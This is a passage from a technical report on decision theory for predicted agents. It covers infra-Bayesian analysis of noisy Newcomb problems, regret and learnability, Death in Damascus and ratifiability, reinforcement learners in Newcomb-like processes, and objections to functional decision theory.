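A second episode is enough to break the tie. Over 100 episodes, the opponent still mispredicts nearly every time, although this leaves only 37% of the probability. Mispredicting in just half of the episodes would leave 61% but lower the mean loss to 0.303.

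If the opponent mispredicted in all 10,000 episodes, almost none of the probability would survive, and the overall loss would be only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Correct predictions throughout would give an overall loss of 0.001, so the opponent mispredicts sparingly. With 89 false predictions, 41% of the probability survives, and the mean loss in that part is about 0.0099, which makes the overall loss about 0.004. With 1,000 false predictions, the overall loss would drop to about 0.000004.

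The agent now ranks the policies correctly but still somewhat undervalues the game, at about \$997,000 per episode instead of the true \$1,000,000. With 100 episodes the error was much larger, and the agent would have given up its place for \$640,000 per episode.

This argument depends on letting a contradiction in one episode cancel losses in all the others. If the agent instead scored each episode separately and added up the worst cases, the opponent could mispredict forever and the two policies would stay tied at 0.989.

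### Rarer errors take longer to matter

For any ε above zero, $\pi_{21}$ has a lower worst case than $\pi_{22}$ from the second episode onwards. But with two episodes the difference is only about ε, so an agent that optimises only approximately could easily miss it if the predictor errs once in a million cases.

Maximising $W_n(k)$ over k gives a bound: the worst-case loss of $\pi_{21}$ exceeds its true loss by at most 0.37/(εn), where 0.37 approximates 1/e. If errors become ten times rarer, the agent therefore needs about ten times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy.

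| ε | Episodes until the worst case falls below 0.1 | Episodes until the opponent stops mispredicting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 35 | 8,991 |
| 0.01 | about 370 | 98,901 |
| 0.001 | about 3,700 | 998,001 |
| 0.0001 | about 37,000 | 9,989,001 |

The last column comes from comparing one false prediction with none. A single false prediction adds nearly 1 to the agent's total loss but cancels a fraction ε of the total. Even an agent that gets a million dollars every time has a total loss of about 0.001n on this scale, because it never gets the extra thousand. Once n reaches 999(1 − ε)/ε, a false prediction cancels at least as much loss as it adds, so the opponent may as well predict correctly every time, and the worst-case loss equals the true loss.

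With ε = 0, the case of a perfect predictor, both columns would be infinite.

### The convergence theorem

The noisy transparent boxes are one case of a general theorem about endless repetition. With infinitely many episodes a plain total may be infinite, so the theorem uses a discounted loss. Discounting weights later episodes less. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* motivates this with a bird that will die one day but has no idea when, and so should care somewhat more about seeds now than about seeds later. If $L_k$ is the loss in episode k and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted loss is

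$$L_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k L_k.$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about more future episodes, roughly 1/(1 − γ) of them. With γ = 0.9999 and ε = 0.01, for example, the worst-case loss of $\pi_{21}$ is about 0.004, as it was for 10,000 equally weighted episodes. The opponent now puts its false predictions at the beginning, where the weights are largest.

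Let $W_\gamma(\pi)$ be the worst-case discounted loss of π in the infra-Bayesian model, and let $T_\gamma(\pi)$ be its true expected discounted loss, when the predictions come from π itself. Here π covers all episodes and may change from one to the next. The theorem says that if a Newcomb-like problem satisfies pseudocausality, then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\min_\pi W_\gamma(\pi)-\min_\pi T_\gamma(\pi)\Big)=0.$$

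It also states that if the policies $\pi_\gamma$ become optimal for the model as γ approaches 1, meaning that $W_\gamma(\pi_\gamma)-\min_\pi W_\gamma(\pi)$ goes to 0, then they become optimal for the original problem in the same sense. The noisy transparent boxes satisfy pseudocausality because an agent that would two-box on seeing a full box sometimes does see one, and then departs from the optimal policy.

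Every policy's worst-case loss in the model is at least its true loss, so the model's optimum is at least $L^*$, the optimal loss for one episode of the original problem. We still need to find a policy whose worst-case loss equals $L^*$.

Suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$, the optimal policy that pseudocausality provides, in every episode. If the opponent predicts a different policy $\pi$ in some episode and a contradiction has zero probability, the agent experiences exactly what a follower of $\pi$ would experience under a correct prediction, and every history that can occur is compatible with $\pi^*$. By pseudocausality, $\pi$ must then be optimal too, so the agent's loss is $L^*$. A false prediction can therefore raise the loss above $L^*$ only if it risks a contradiction. Because there are finitely many predictions, there is some $s < 1$ such that, under every harmful prediction, the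 probability of avoiding a contradiction is at most $s$. In the noisy problem, $s = 1 - \varepsilon$.

If the opponent makes m harmful predictions, the agent's expected loss is at most $s^m$, because at most that much probability survives. It is also at most $1-\gamma^m+\gamma^m L^*$, which is what the agent would lose if the harmful predictions all came first and each caused a loss of 1. When m is large, the first bound is close to 0. When m is small compared with 1/(1 − γ), the second is close to $L^*$. As γ approaches 1, eventually no m keeps both bounds well above $L^*$.

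The second half of the theorem then follows. If $W_\gamma(\pi_\gamma)$ approaches the model's optimum, it approaches $L^*$. The true loss $T_\gamma(\pi_\gamma)$ lies between $L^*$ and $W_\gamma(\pi_\gamma)$, so it also approaches $L^*$.

This argument also gives an explicit rate, derived here. Every harmful prediction destroys at least a share 1 − s of the probability that reaches it, and the total destroyed can't exceed 1. The probabilities of reaching the harmful predictions therefore add up to at most 1/(1 − s). Each such episode has a weight of at most 1 − γ, so the model's optimum exceeds the true one by at most (1 − γ)/(1 − s). For the noisy boxes this bound is (1 − γ)/ε, so the approximation is good only if the agent's horizon of 1/(1 − γ) episodes is much longer than the 1/ε episodes the predictor typically takes to make a mistake.

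### Regret and learnability

The results so far are for an agent that already has the right model and plans with it. The episode counts in the tables show how long the game must be for the model to rank and value policies well, not how long an agent takes to learn that it faces this predictor.

Learning theory measures that with regret, which under an infra-Bayesian hypothesis M compares worst-case losses:

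$$\mathrm{Reg}_{M,\gamma}(\pi)=W^M_\gamma(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}W^M_\gamma(\pi').$$

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so the same $\pi_\gamma$ has to work for all of them.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of an unlearnable class with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven (the lowest possible loss for ever) and any other first move leads to hell (the highest possible loss for ever). The other environment swaps these outcomes. An agent that makes the first move with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however patient it is.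 Such an irrevocable mistake is called a trap. A predictor could create the same kind of trap if it judged the agent only once, in the first episode, and then filled or emptied the box for ever on that basis. Making a new prediction in each episode prevents this.

Suppose the agent considers a learnable class of two hypotheses. Under the first, it faces the noisy predictor with ε = 0.01. Under the second, the large box is full 1% of the time whatever the agent's policy. The agent should one-box on a full box in the first case and two-box in the second. But as long as it always two-boxes, it sees a full box 1% of the time under both hypotheses, so it has to change its policy to learn which hypothesis is true.

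The agent could follow $\pi_{21}$ for 2,000 episodes, then continue if at least half of the boxes were full and two-box from then on if not. Under the second hypothesis, this trial costs it a thousand dollars on each of about 20 full boxes. Under the first, the opponent could try to fool the agent by leaving more than 1,000 boxes empty, but then less than 0.005% of the probability would remain. If the trial gets longer as γ approaches 1 but takes up a shrinking share of the agent's future, the regret goes to 0 under both hypotheses.

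An agent doesn't need a trial designed by hand. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains that, for ordinary environments, an agent that minimises its expected loss under a prior will learn any learnable countable class if the prior gives every hypothesis in it some weight. The same result holds for infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

Low regret indicates good performance only if the benchmark is good. In the full-box problem with a perfect predictor, the lowest worst-case loss in the model is 0.999, so an agent that always two-boxes has no regret, even though it misses a million dollars in every episode. When pseudocausality holds, the convergence theorem guarantees that if an agent's regret under the model goes to 0, its loss in the original problem approaches the true optimum.

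### Learning speed and missing models

The theorem concerns a limit and gives no learning speed, so a learner could satisfy the definition of learnability and still take an extremely long time to learn.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, do prove bounds on how fast regret grows in a related setting. Each of their hypotheses assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick a different distribution from the set in each round, possibly in response to what the agent has done. For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they show that total regret over T episodes can be kept to the order of $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The mean regret per episode then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. However, their algorithm is not computationally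 efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match this dependence on T. Aryal and colleagues concede that the regret bounds for their infra-Bayesian agent grow linearly with time, which would allow a mean regret that never shrinks.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, as this report does. This benchmark is fairly lenient, and the paper points out that it is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. There is good reason for the leniency, since Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

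The $\sqrt{T}$ bound does not carry over directly to the noisy boxes. Appel and Kosoy use ordinary probability distributions, so a contradiction would have to become an outcome with loss 0 in its own episode. It would no longer cancel the losses from other episodes, and $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ would remain tied. Their framework does allow an episode's whole policy to count as a single action, with outcomes that depend on it in any way. The agent could then try the four policies and learn which ones pay a million dollars. This would work even with a perfect predictor, as long as the prediction tracks the policy the agent picks in each episode. But the number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations, and 20 observations with two actions already give more than a million.

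The theorem also assumes that the agent has the right model among its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the corresponding assumption in classical Bayesian learning, that one of the agent's hypotheses matches the true environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified, and an agent that learns a true hypothesis of this kind does at least as well as that hypothesis can guarantee.

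That guarantee may be very weak. Suppose an agent has never considered predictors, and its only hypothesis that fits the noisy boxes is that the small box holds a thousand dollars and the large box could hold anything. This hypothesis is true, but the best it can guarantee is a loss of at most 0.999, which means earning at least a thousand dollars per episode. An agent that always two-boxes averages \$11,000, which meets the guarantee, so by its own standard it doesn't need to learn anything more.

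## Death in Damascus and predictors that read probabilities

In every problem so far, at least one optimal policy was deterministic, meaning that it prescribed a definite action in each situation. In Death in Damascus, every deterministic policy incurs the worst possible loss, and the agent does better by randomising. A predictor can then know the agent's policy exactly without knowing what the agent will do.

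### No safe city

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes the Death in Damascus story as Allan Gibbard and William Harper told it in 1978. A man in Damascus runs into Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death's appointments come from a book compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book lists the city he is in.

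Let dying have loss 1 and escaping have loss 0.

| | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 1 | 0 |
| **Go to Aleppo** | 0 | 1 |

If the man thinks the book lists Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he notices that he is about to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. Deciding to stay then gives him evidence that the book lists Damascus. Causal decision theory therefore gives him no steady answer, whereas in Newcomb's problem it always recommends two-boxing, which is better whatever the predictor expects.

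A mixed policy gives each action a probability. The man observes nothing before he chooses, so his mixed policy is a single number p, the probability that he goes to Aleppo. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death reads p and then goes to Aleppo with that same probability, by an independent draw. Going to Aleppo therefore has an expected loss of p and staying in Damascus has an expected loss of 1 − p. The policy as a whole has the expected loss

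$$L(p)=p\cdot p+(1-p)(1-p)=1-2p(1-p).$$

Either definite choice has a loss of 1. The lowest loss is 1/2, at p = 1/2, so the man should toss a fair coin. This is also the only stable policy, because if p is above 1/2, Aleppo is the more dangerous city and he has a reason to go there less often, and if p is below 1/2, the same is true of Damascus.

At p = 1/2 the two cities are equally dangerous, so comparing the actions gives the man no reason to keep the coin fair. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds it strange that under the standard theory, if a mixture is rational, then so is each action in it and any other lottery over those actions. Scoring whole policies removes the puzzle in this case, because if the man used any other lottery, Death would read its probabilities and L(p) would rise.

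### Can Death predict the coin?

The fair coin helps only if Death can't foresee how it will land. If he can, every policy has a loss of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also assumes he can't when it describes the coin toss as a stable choice. Armendt mentions a variant by Paul Weirich in which Death breaks off his other appointments to hunt down anyone who randomises. He also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options the agent didn't originally have.

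The assumption is harder to justify when the randomness comes from inside the agent. A man who is exactly undecided still ends up in one city or the other, so something has to break the tie. Schwarz argues that treating the tie-breaking process as chance is implausible if somebody can predict its outcome. *Dicing with death* discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death cannot predict a coin toss but can predict whatever breaks the man's tie.

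Suppose that tossing the coin adds a loss of 0.01. Death knows how an evenly undecided man will break the tie, so the man's true loss is 1 without the coin and 0.51 with it. But if he regards his own tie-breaking as chance, he assigns each city a loss of 1/2 and sees no reason to toss the coin.

### Ratifiability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make evidential decision theory give the same recommendations as causal decision theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act informally as one that is optimal if chosen. To extend this to mixed policies, let $\ell_\pi(a)$ be the expected loss of action a when the predictor has read policy π. Then π is ratifiable if

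$$\pi(a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \ell_\pi(a)=\min_{b}\,\ell_\pi(b).$$

An optimal policy instead minimises $\sum_a\pi(a)\,\ell_\pi(a)$ over all policies. When we test for optimality, we change the policy, so the predictor's reading of π changes too, whereas in the test for ratifiability we change only the action and keep that reading fixed.

Both tests differ from the consistency condition, which only requires the predictor to read the policy the agent actually follows. Every policy, good or bad, meets that condition here.

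In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable and optimal policies differ. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability p with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing brings 10 if the predictor expects it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing brings 15 or 5. Rescaled to losses, these payoffs become 1/3 or 1 for one-boxing and 0 or 2/3 for two-boxing, the same as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. For any p, the expected loss from two-boxing is 1/3 lower than from one-boxing, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. But the policy's expected loss is 2/3 − p/3, so the optimal policy is always to one-box.

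| Policy | Correctly predicted | Optimal | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, always one-box | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomb's problem, always two-box | Yes | No | Yes |
| Death in Damascus, fair coin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death in Damascus, always go to Aleppo | Yes | No | No |

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each pick a or b. Both get 2 if they both pick a, 1 if they both pick b, and 0 if they differ. Bell and colleagues find three ratifiable policies: always a, always b, and a with probability 1/3. On a scale where a payoff of 2 has loss 0 and a payoff of 0 has loss 1, these policies have losses of 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The third policy is the worst available, because no policy in this game has a loss above 2/3.

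If the agent cannot randomise, there may be no ratifiable policy. Skyrms's example is a mean demon that takes 50 from agents it correctly expects to choose act 1, takes 100 from those it correctly expects to choose act 2, and takes nothing when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gallow and Barnett's proposal for such cases, which ranks each option by how well it compares with the alternative, given that the agent chooses it. Act 1 falls short by 50 and act 2 by 100, so the proposal favours act 1, which is also the better of the two definite policies. The proposal still favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

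Ratifiability resembles Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) replaces that condition with a different kind of fixed point. Its players assume that everyone knows the outcome in advance and how the others reason, and an equilibrium is an outcome that is stable given this knowledge. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes this assumption as a perfect correlation between a decision and its prediction. If the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes, exactly one such equilibrium exists, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Games written as a table of strategies have at most one such equilibrium, and some have none. Because the prediction varies with the decision,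 this approach is closer to scoring whole policies than to ratifiability.

### Newcomb-like decision processes

A learning algorithm tries actions and keeps track of the results, without a table of losses to reason about. Bell and colleagues asked what happens to standard algorithms of this kind when the environment reads their action probabilities.

They define a Newcomb-like decision process by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a discount factor γ and two functions:

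$$T:S\times A\times\Pi\to\Delta S,\qquad R:S\times A\times S\times\Pi\to\Delta\mathbb{R}.$$

Here Π is the set of mixed policies, which assign a probability to each action in each state. T gives the distribution of the next state and R that of the reward, which is bounded. If T and R did not take the policy as an input, this would be a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Unlike the policies in earlier problems, mixed policies respond only to the current state rather than the whole sequence of observations, but they can randomise.

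Unlike the other players in game theory, the environment doesn't have to choose its best response to the agent. Bell and colleagues wanted to include drivers who react to a self-driving car's habits without calculating their own expected utility.

A process is continuous if T and R vary continuously with the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues expect many realistic cases to be continuous, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to work out the exact probabilities and have to estimate them by sampling. For example, if Death samples the man's choice three times and goes to the majority city, he goes to Aleppo with probability 3p² − 2p³, which has no jumps. The results in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* also require continuity.

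Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. A discontinuous process may have none. Suppose Death reads p exactly and goes to Aleppo if p is at least 1/2 and to Damascus otherwise. Whatever p is, one city is certainly safe, but the man goes to the other at least half the time, so no policy is ratifiable. The fair coin is still optimal, with a loss of 1/2.

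### What value-based learners can converge to

The agents that Bell and colleagues studied are value-based and model-free. They keep an estimate Q(a) of how good each action is in each state, without trying to model how the environment works. In a problem with one state, and with losses in place of rewards, the update after taking action a is

$$Q(a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\eta)\,Q(a)+\eta\cdot\text{loss},$$

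where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With several states, the update also includes an estimate of what the next state is worth.

The agent needs a rule for turning estimates into probabilities. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the lowest estimated loss with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. A softmax agent gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{-Q(a)/\beta}$, where β is the temperature. At high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly, and at low temperatures it mostly chooses the actions with the lowest estimates. Both agents normally explore less over time.

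The main theorem requires that, in the limit, the agent almost always chooses actions with the lowest estimated loss, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true losses under that policy. Any policy it converges to is then ratifiable in every state it visits infinitely often. Otherwise, some action it keeps taking would eventually have a higher estimated loss than another, and the agent would shift away from it.

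In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can converge only to two-boxing, with a loss of 2/3 instead of 1/3. The predictor reads the learner's current policy correctly at every step, but within any short stretch of episodes the learner sees that two-boxing does better than one-boxing, and it has no estimate that compares policies.

If an agent explores only finitely often, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so the theorem requires only that those actions have equal losses. Any definite policy meets this requirement, including one-boxing. A learner that happens to stop trying two-boxing early can therefore do better than one that explores thoroughly.

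Even this weaker condition can exclude the optimal policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the agent takes $a_1$ with probability $p$. The reward for $a_1$ is $1-100(p-\tfrac12)^2$, and the reward for $a_2$ is always 1 lower. The optimal policy is $p = 0.505$, which mixes two actions with unequal rewards. If loss is scaled so that the best possible reward, 1, has a loss of 0 and the worst, −25, has a loss of 1, this policy has a loss of about 0.02. The only ratifiable policy is to take $a_1$ every time, which has a loss of about 0.96.

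### Learners that never settle

A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, but an ε-greedy agent with small ε always strongly favours one city. It therefore cannot converge if it keeps exploring. When the agent favours Aleppo, Death is usually there, so the agent does better on its occasional stays in Damascus and eventually comes to favour Damascus. Death is then usually in Damascus, and the agent eventually switches back.

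Counting the agent's trips would be misleading. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and the agent makes half of its trips to each city in the long run. This looks like the optimal policy, but Death knows which city the agent favours at any given time. The agent's loss is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.98, while choosing each city by a coin flip would give a loss of 0.5.

Softmax agents can mix evenly, but they may not learn to. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy is to mix uniformly. Near that policy, taking an action more often makes it more rewarding, which pushes the learner further away. They proved that a softmax agent almost surely fails to converge to that policy if it cools slowly and explores infinitely often.

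The simulations use a modified Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo brings a reward of 5 instead of 0, which is a loss of 1/2. If the agent chooses Aleppo with probability p, the expected loss is p/2 in Aleppo and 1 − p in Damascus. These are equal at p = 2/3, and this policy is both ratifiable and optimal, with a loss of 1/3. The change makes it possible to distinguish a learner that has found the right mixture from one that chooses uniformly because its temperature is still high.

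The softmax agents had a temperature of $n^{-k}$ after n steps, so a larger k means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as converged if, after 5,000 steps, the agent's estimated reward for going to Aleppo was at least 5.5, a loss of at most 0.45. The right mixture gives Aleppo a loss of about 0.33, while an agent stuck on going there would estimate a loss of 0.5. They made 20,000 runs for each k, at intervals of 0.025. The convergence curve had a kink at k = 0.5, and between 0.5 and 0.55 they made 510,000 runs for each k, at intervals of 0.005. The agents converged reliably when they cooled slowly enough.

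Slow cooling did not seem to help in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent has the same policy as the agent. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. It wins and loses equally often, so the optimal policy is to always play the same move and draw. But then a different move would win, so this policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to mix uniformly, which makes losses as common as they can be. In five runs of a softmax agent, the policy did not settle. In five runs of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01, even the share of past episodes in which it had played rock kept swinging, over longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither agent converges.

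There are proven limits on the long-run share of time an agent can give each action, if its exploration fades and it otherwise takes a single favourite action. If several actions keep a positive share, always taking any one of them must give the same loss as always taking any other. While the agent favours one of them, some other action must look at least as good, or the agent would never switch. Death in Damascus meets both conditions. Newcomb's problem fails the first because always one-boxing and always two-boxing have different losses, so the agent can't divide its time between them indefinitely.

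### An agent that scores whole policies

The infra-Bayesian model used for the earlier problems checks each action against a definite prediction. Suppose a man goes to Aleppo with probability p. If his opponent predicts Aleppo, the man's loss is p, and the remaining probability, 1 − p, is that of going to Damascus, which contradicts the prediction. If the opponent predicts Damascus, the loss is 1 − p. The worst-case loss is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the model gives the right policy and the right loss.

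This agreement is a coincidence. The model assigns loss 0 to the man's escape because it counts the escape as a contradiction, and the true loss of escaping happens to be 0 as well. If life on the run had a loss of 0.2, the coin toss would have a true loss of 0.6, but the model would still give 0.5. When Death reads probabilities, an escape is not a contradiction, because one trip to Aleppo is compatible with a prediction of "Aleppo with probability one half".

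Aryal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the agent's beliefs a function of its policy, as with the acausal hypotheses for transparent boxes. Their program divides the range of policies into a finite list of candidates. At each step, it selects the candidate with the best worst-case value and samples an action from it. It then passes both the policy and the action to the simulated environment, so the predictor always reads the agent's current policy.

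In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy r fills the opaque box with probability p(2r − 1) + 1 − r, by the formula from the first section, and the agent gets the extra dollar with probability 1 − p. Since the best outcome is 11 dollars and the worst is nothing, the expected loss is

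$$L(p)=1-\frac{10\,[\,p(2r-1)+1-r\,]+(1-p)}{11}=\frac{10r-(20r-11)\,p}{11}.$$

If r is above 0.55, 20r − 11 is positive and one-boxing more often lowers the loss. If r is below 0.55, the agent should always two-box. At exactly 0.55, every policy has a loss of 1/2.

| Accuracy r | Always one-box | Always two-box | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.455 | Two-box |
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Any |
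| 0.75 | 0.318 | 0.682 | One-box |
| 1.00 | 0.091 | 0.909 | One-box |

For a prize M and a sure amount s, the same calculation gives a threshold of r = 1/2 + s/(2M). With Nozick's payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxing is optimal if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

For any fixed prediction, two-boxing earns a dollar more than one-boxing, so it is the only ratifiable policy however accurate the predictor is. A value-based learner that keeps exploring could therefore converge only to two-boxing, even with a perfect predictor.

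Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1, averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and compared them with the calculated optimum. The program chose the optimal policy throughout, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing at 0.55. They add that the same approach finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game. When the best policy is mixed, the program can only get as close to it as the list of candidates allows. For instance, a list in steps of 0.1 doesn't contain p = 2/3, and the nearest candidate, 0.7, has a loss of 0.335 instead of 0.333 in the asymmetric version.

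The program is given the payoffs and the accuracy, so each policy leads to a single known distribution. The worst-case rule then reduces to ordinary expected value. The experiment confirms that an agent will one-box if it scores whole policies with a correct formula for how the prediction depends on them.

They also claim the agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas evidential decision theory does so for a different reason. The experiment can't support this, since an evidential agent that conditioned on its policy would calculate the same losses.

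The contrast with Bell and colleagues' learners also doesn't show an advantage of infra-Bayesianism in particular. Those learners had to discover the payoffs by trial and error, and they assigned values to actions rather than policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to policies. Such learners typically converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, which is one-boxing in Aryal and colleagues' game with an accurate predictor.

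A test of learning would have to withhold at least the predictor's accuracy from the agent. Even then, the agent would have the right formula except for one number. An agent with no hypothesis in which the box's contents depend on its policy could one-box for a while against a perfect predictor, find the box full every time, and conclude that the box is always full and that it should start taking both boxes.

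## A predictor that simulates the agent

A predictor that has a copy of the agent's program can run it on a description of the two boxes, without analysing it, and fill the closed box according to what the program takes. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reports an argument by the philosopher David Lewis that Newcomb's problem needs only some process that could serve to predict the agent. A replica facing the same choice is such a process, so Newcomb's problem is a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which the simulation is the twin.

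The simulated choice and the real one agree, but neither causes the other. An agent that imagines taking a different option therefore needs a reason to imagine the simulation choosing differently too. In functional decision theory, the reason is that both choices are outputs of the same mathematical function. A second approach relies on the agent's uncertainty about whether it is the simulation, and a third treats the agent's policy as an ordinary cause of both choices.

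### Setting the output of a function

Functional decision theory treats the simulated choice and the real one as outputs of the same mathematical function. An agent that follows it asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer the theory as a replacement for both causal and evidential decision theory, which they think face different counterexamples.

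The theory uses a graph with a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow from each node to whatever depends directly on it. In Newcomb's problem, the graph looks like this:

```
                  +--> Action -----------------------+
                  |                                  |
Function output --+                                  +--> Outcome
                  |                                  |
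                  +--> Prediction --> Closed box ----+
                           ^
                           |
                        Accuracy
```

"Accuracy" stands for whatever makes the predictor right or wrong on this occasion. To evaluate an option, the agent sets one node by hand and follows the arrows forward. Anything the arrows don't reach keeps its old probabilities. Causal decision theory sets the action, which affects only the outcome. Functional decision theory sets the function's output, so it picks the action a that minimises

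$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G)=a)\big],$$

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the decision function when it runs on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The expected losses below use the finer scale from the closed-box problem, and q is the probability that the box is full when the agent sets only its action.

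| Node that the agent sets | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Function output | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011 | 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.989 |
| Action | 1 − 0.999q | 0.999 − 0.999q |

Setting the action makes two-boxing better by 0.001 for every q. Setting the function's output makes one-boxing far better, because the prediction changes too.

Evidential decision theory gives the same losses as the first row, but it differs from functional decision theory on the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of its carriers lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth a thousand dollars to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth a million. Evidential decision theory recommends refraining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In the graph, no arrow leads from the agent's function to the lesion, so functional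 decision theory uses the same probability of cancer, p, for both choices. Smoking then has a loss of 0.999p and refraining 0.001 + 0.999p, so the agent smokes. The agent's function doesn't affect the termites in XOR blackmail either, which is why an agent following functional decision theory doesn't pay there.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. Such an agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. But it would turn down an offer to bind itself not to smoke, since this wouldn't affect whether it gets cancer.

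They call the relation that the arrows represent "subjunctive dependence". It includes logical dependence and ordinary causation but excludes coincidence. For example, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink, the match is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

### Supposing that mathematics were different

A mathematical function has one output for each input. If the agent's function outputs one-boxing, then "the function outputs two-boxing" is false in every possible world, just as 7 × 8 = 54 is. But to evaluate two-boxing, the agent still has to work out what would follow if that statement were true.

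Barnett's objection uses the rule of classical logic that every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the function outputs one-boxing. If the agent then supposes that it outputs two-boxing, the agent has a contradiction and can derive that the closed box is full. Two-boxing then seems to have a loss of 0, lower than 0.011, so the agent should two-box. Schwarz makes a similar point about proofs by contradiction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows. By that standard, any absurdity would follow if the function recommended two-boxing, including that the box contains a round square.

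Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to change only what depends on the function's output, but it is hard to say where the changes should stop. Suppose that the agent's program one-boxes only if a certain large number is prime, and it is prime. If imagining that the program two-boxes means imagining that the number is not prime, the change would also affect a bank whose security relies on that number.

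Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities may violate the ordinary rules of probability. While the agent supposes the false output, it presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies a different output. The agent is then certain of some statements without being certain of what follows from them.

He also asks what happens to the function's other outputs. An agent deciding whether to pay a small fee might suppose that its function outputs "pay" in this case. If this supposition also changed the function's output in blackmail cases, the agent could refuse a worthwhile purchase because of how it would fare against blackmailers. To prevent this, the theory has to specify which other outputs stay fixed.

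Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about both the twin prime conjecture and its negation, although one of the two is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output, and people seem to answer these fairly well.

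The comparison with the twin prime conjecture is only partly convincing. It fits an agent that is still deliberating and so doesn't know what its function will output. But someone unsure about a conjecture treats a proof of it as new information. If the agent merely treated "my function outputs smoking" as new information, it would also update its belief about whether it has the lesion, and the theory would lose its advantage over evidential decision theory.

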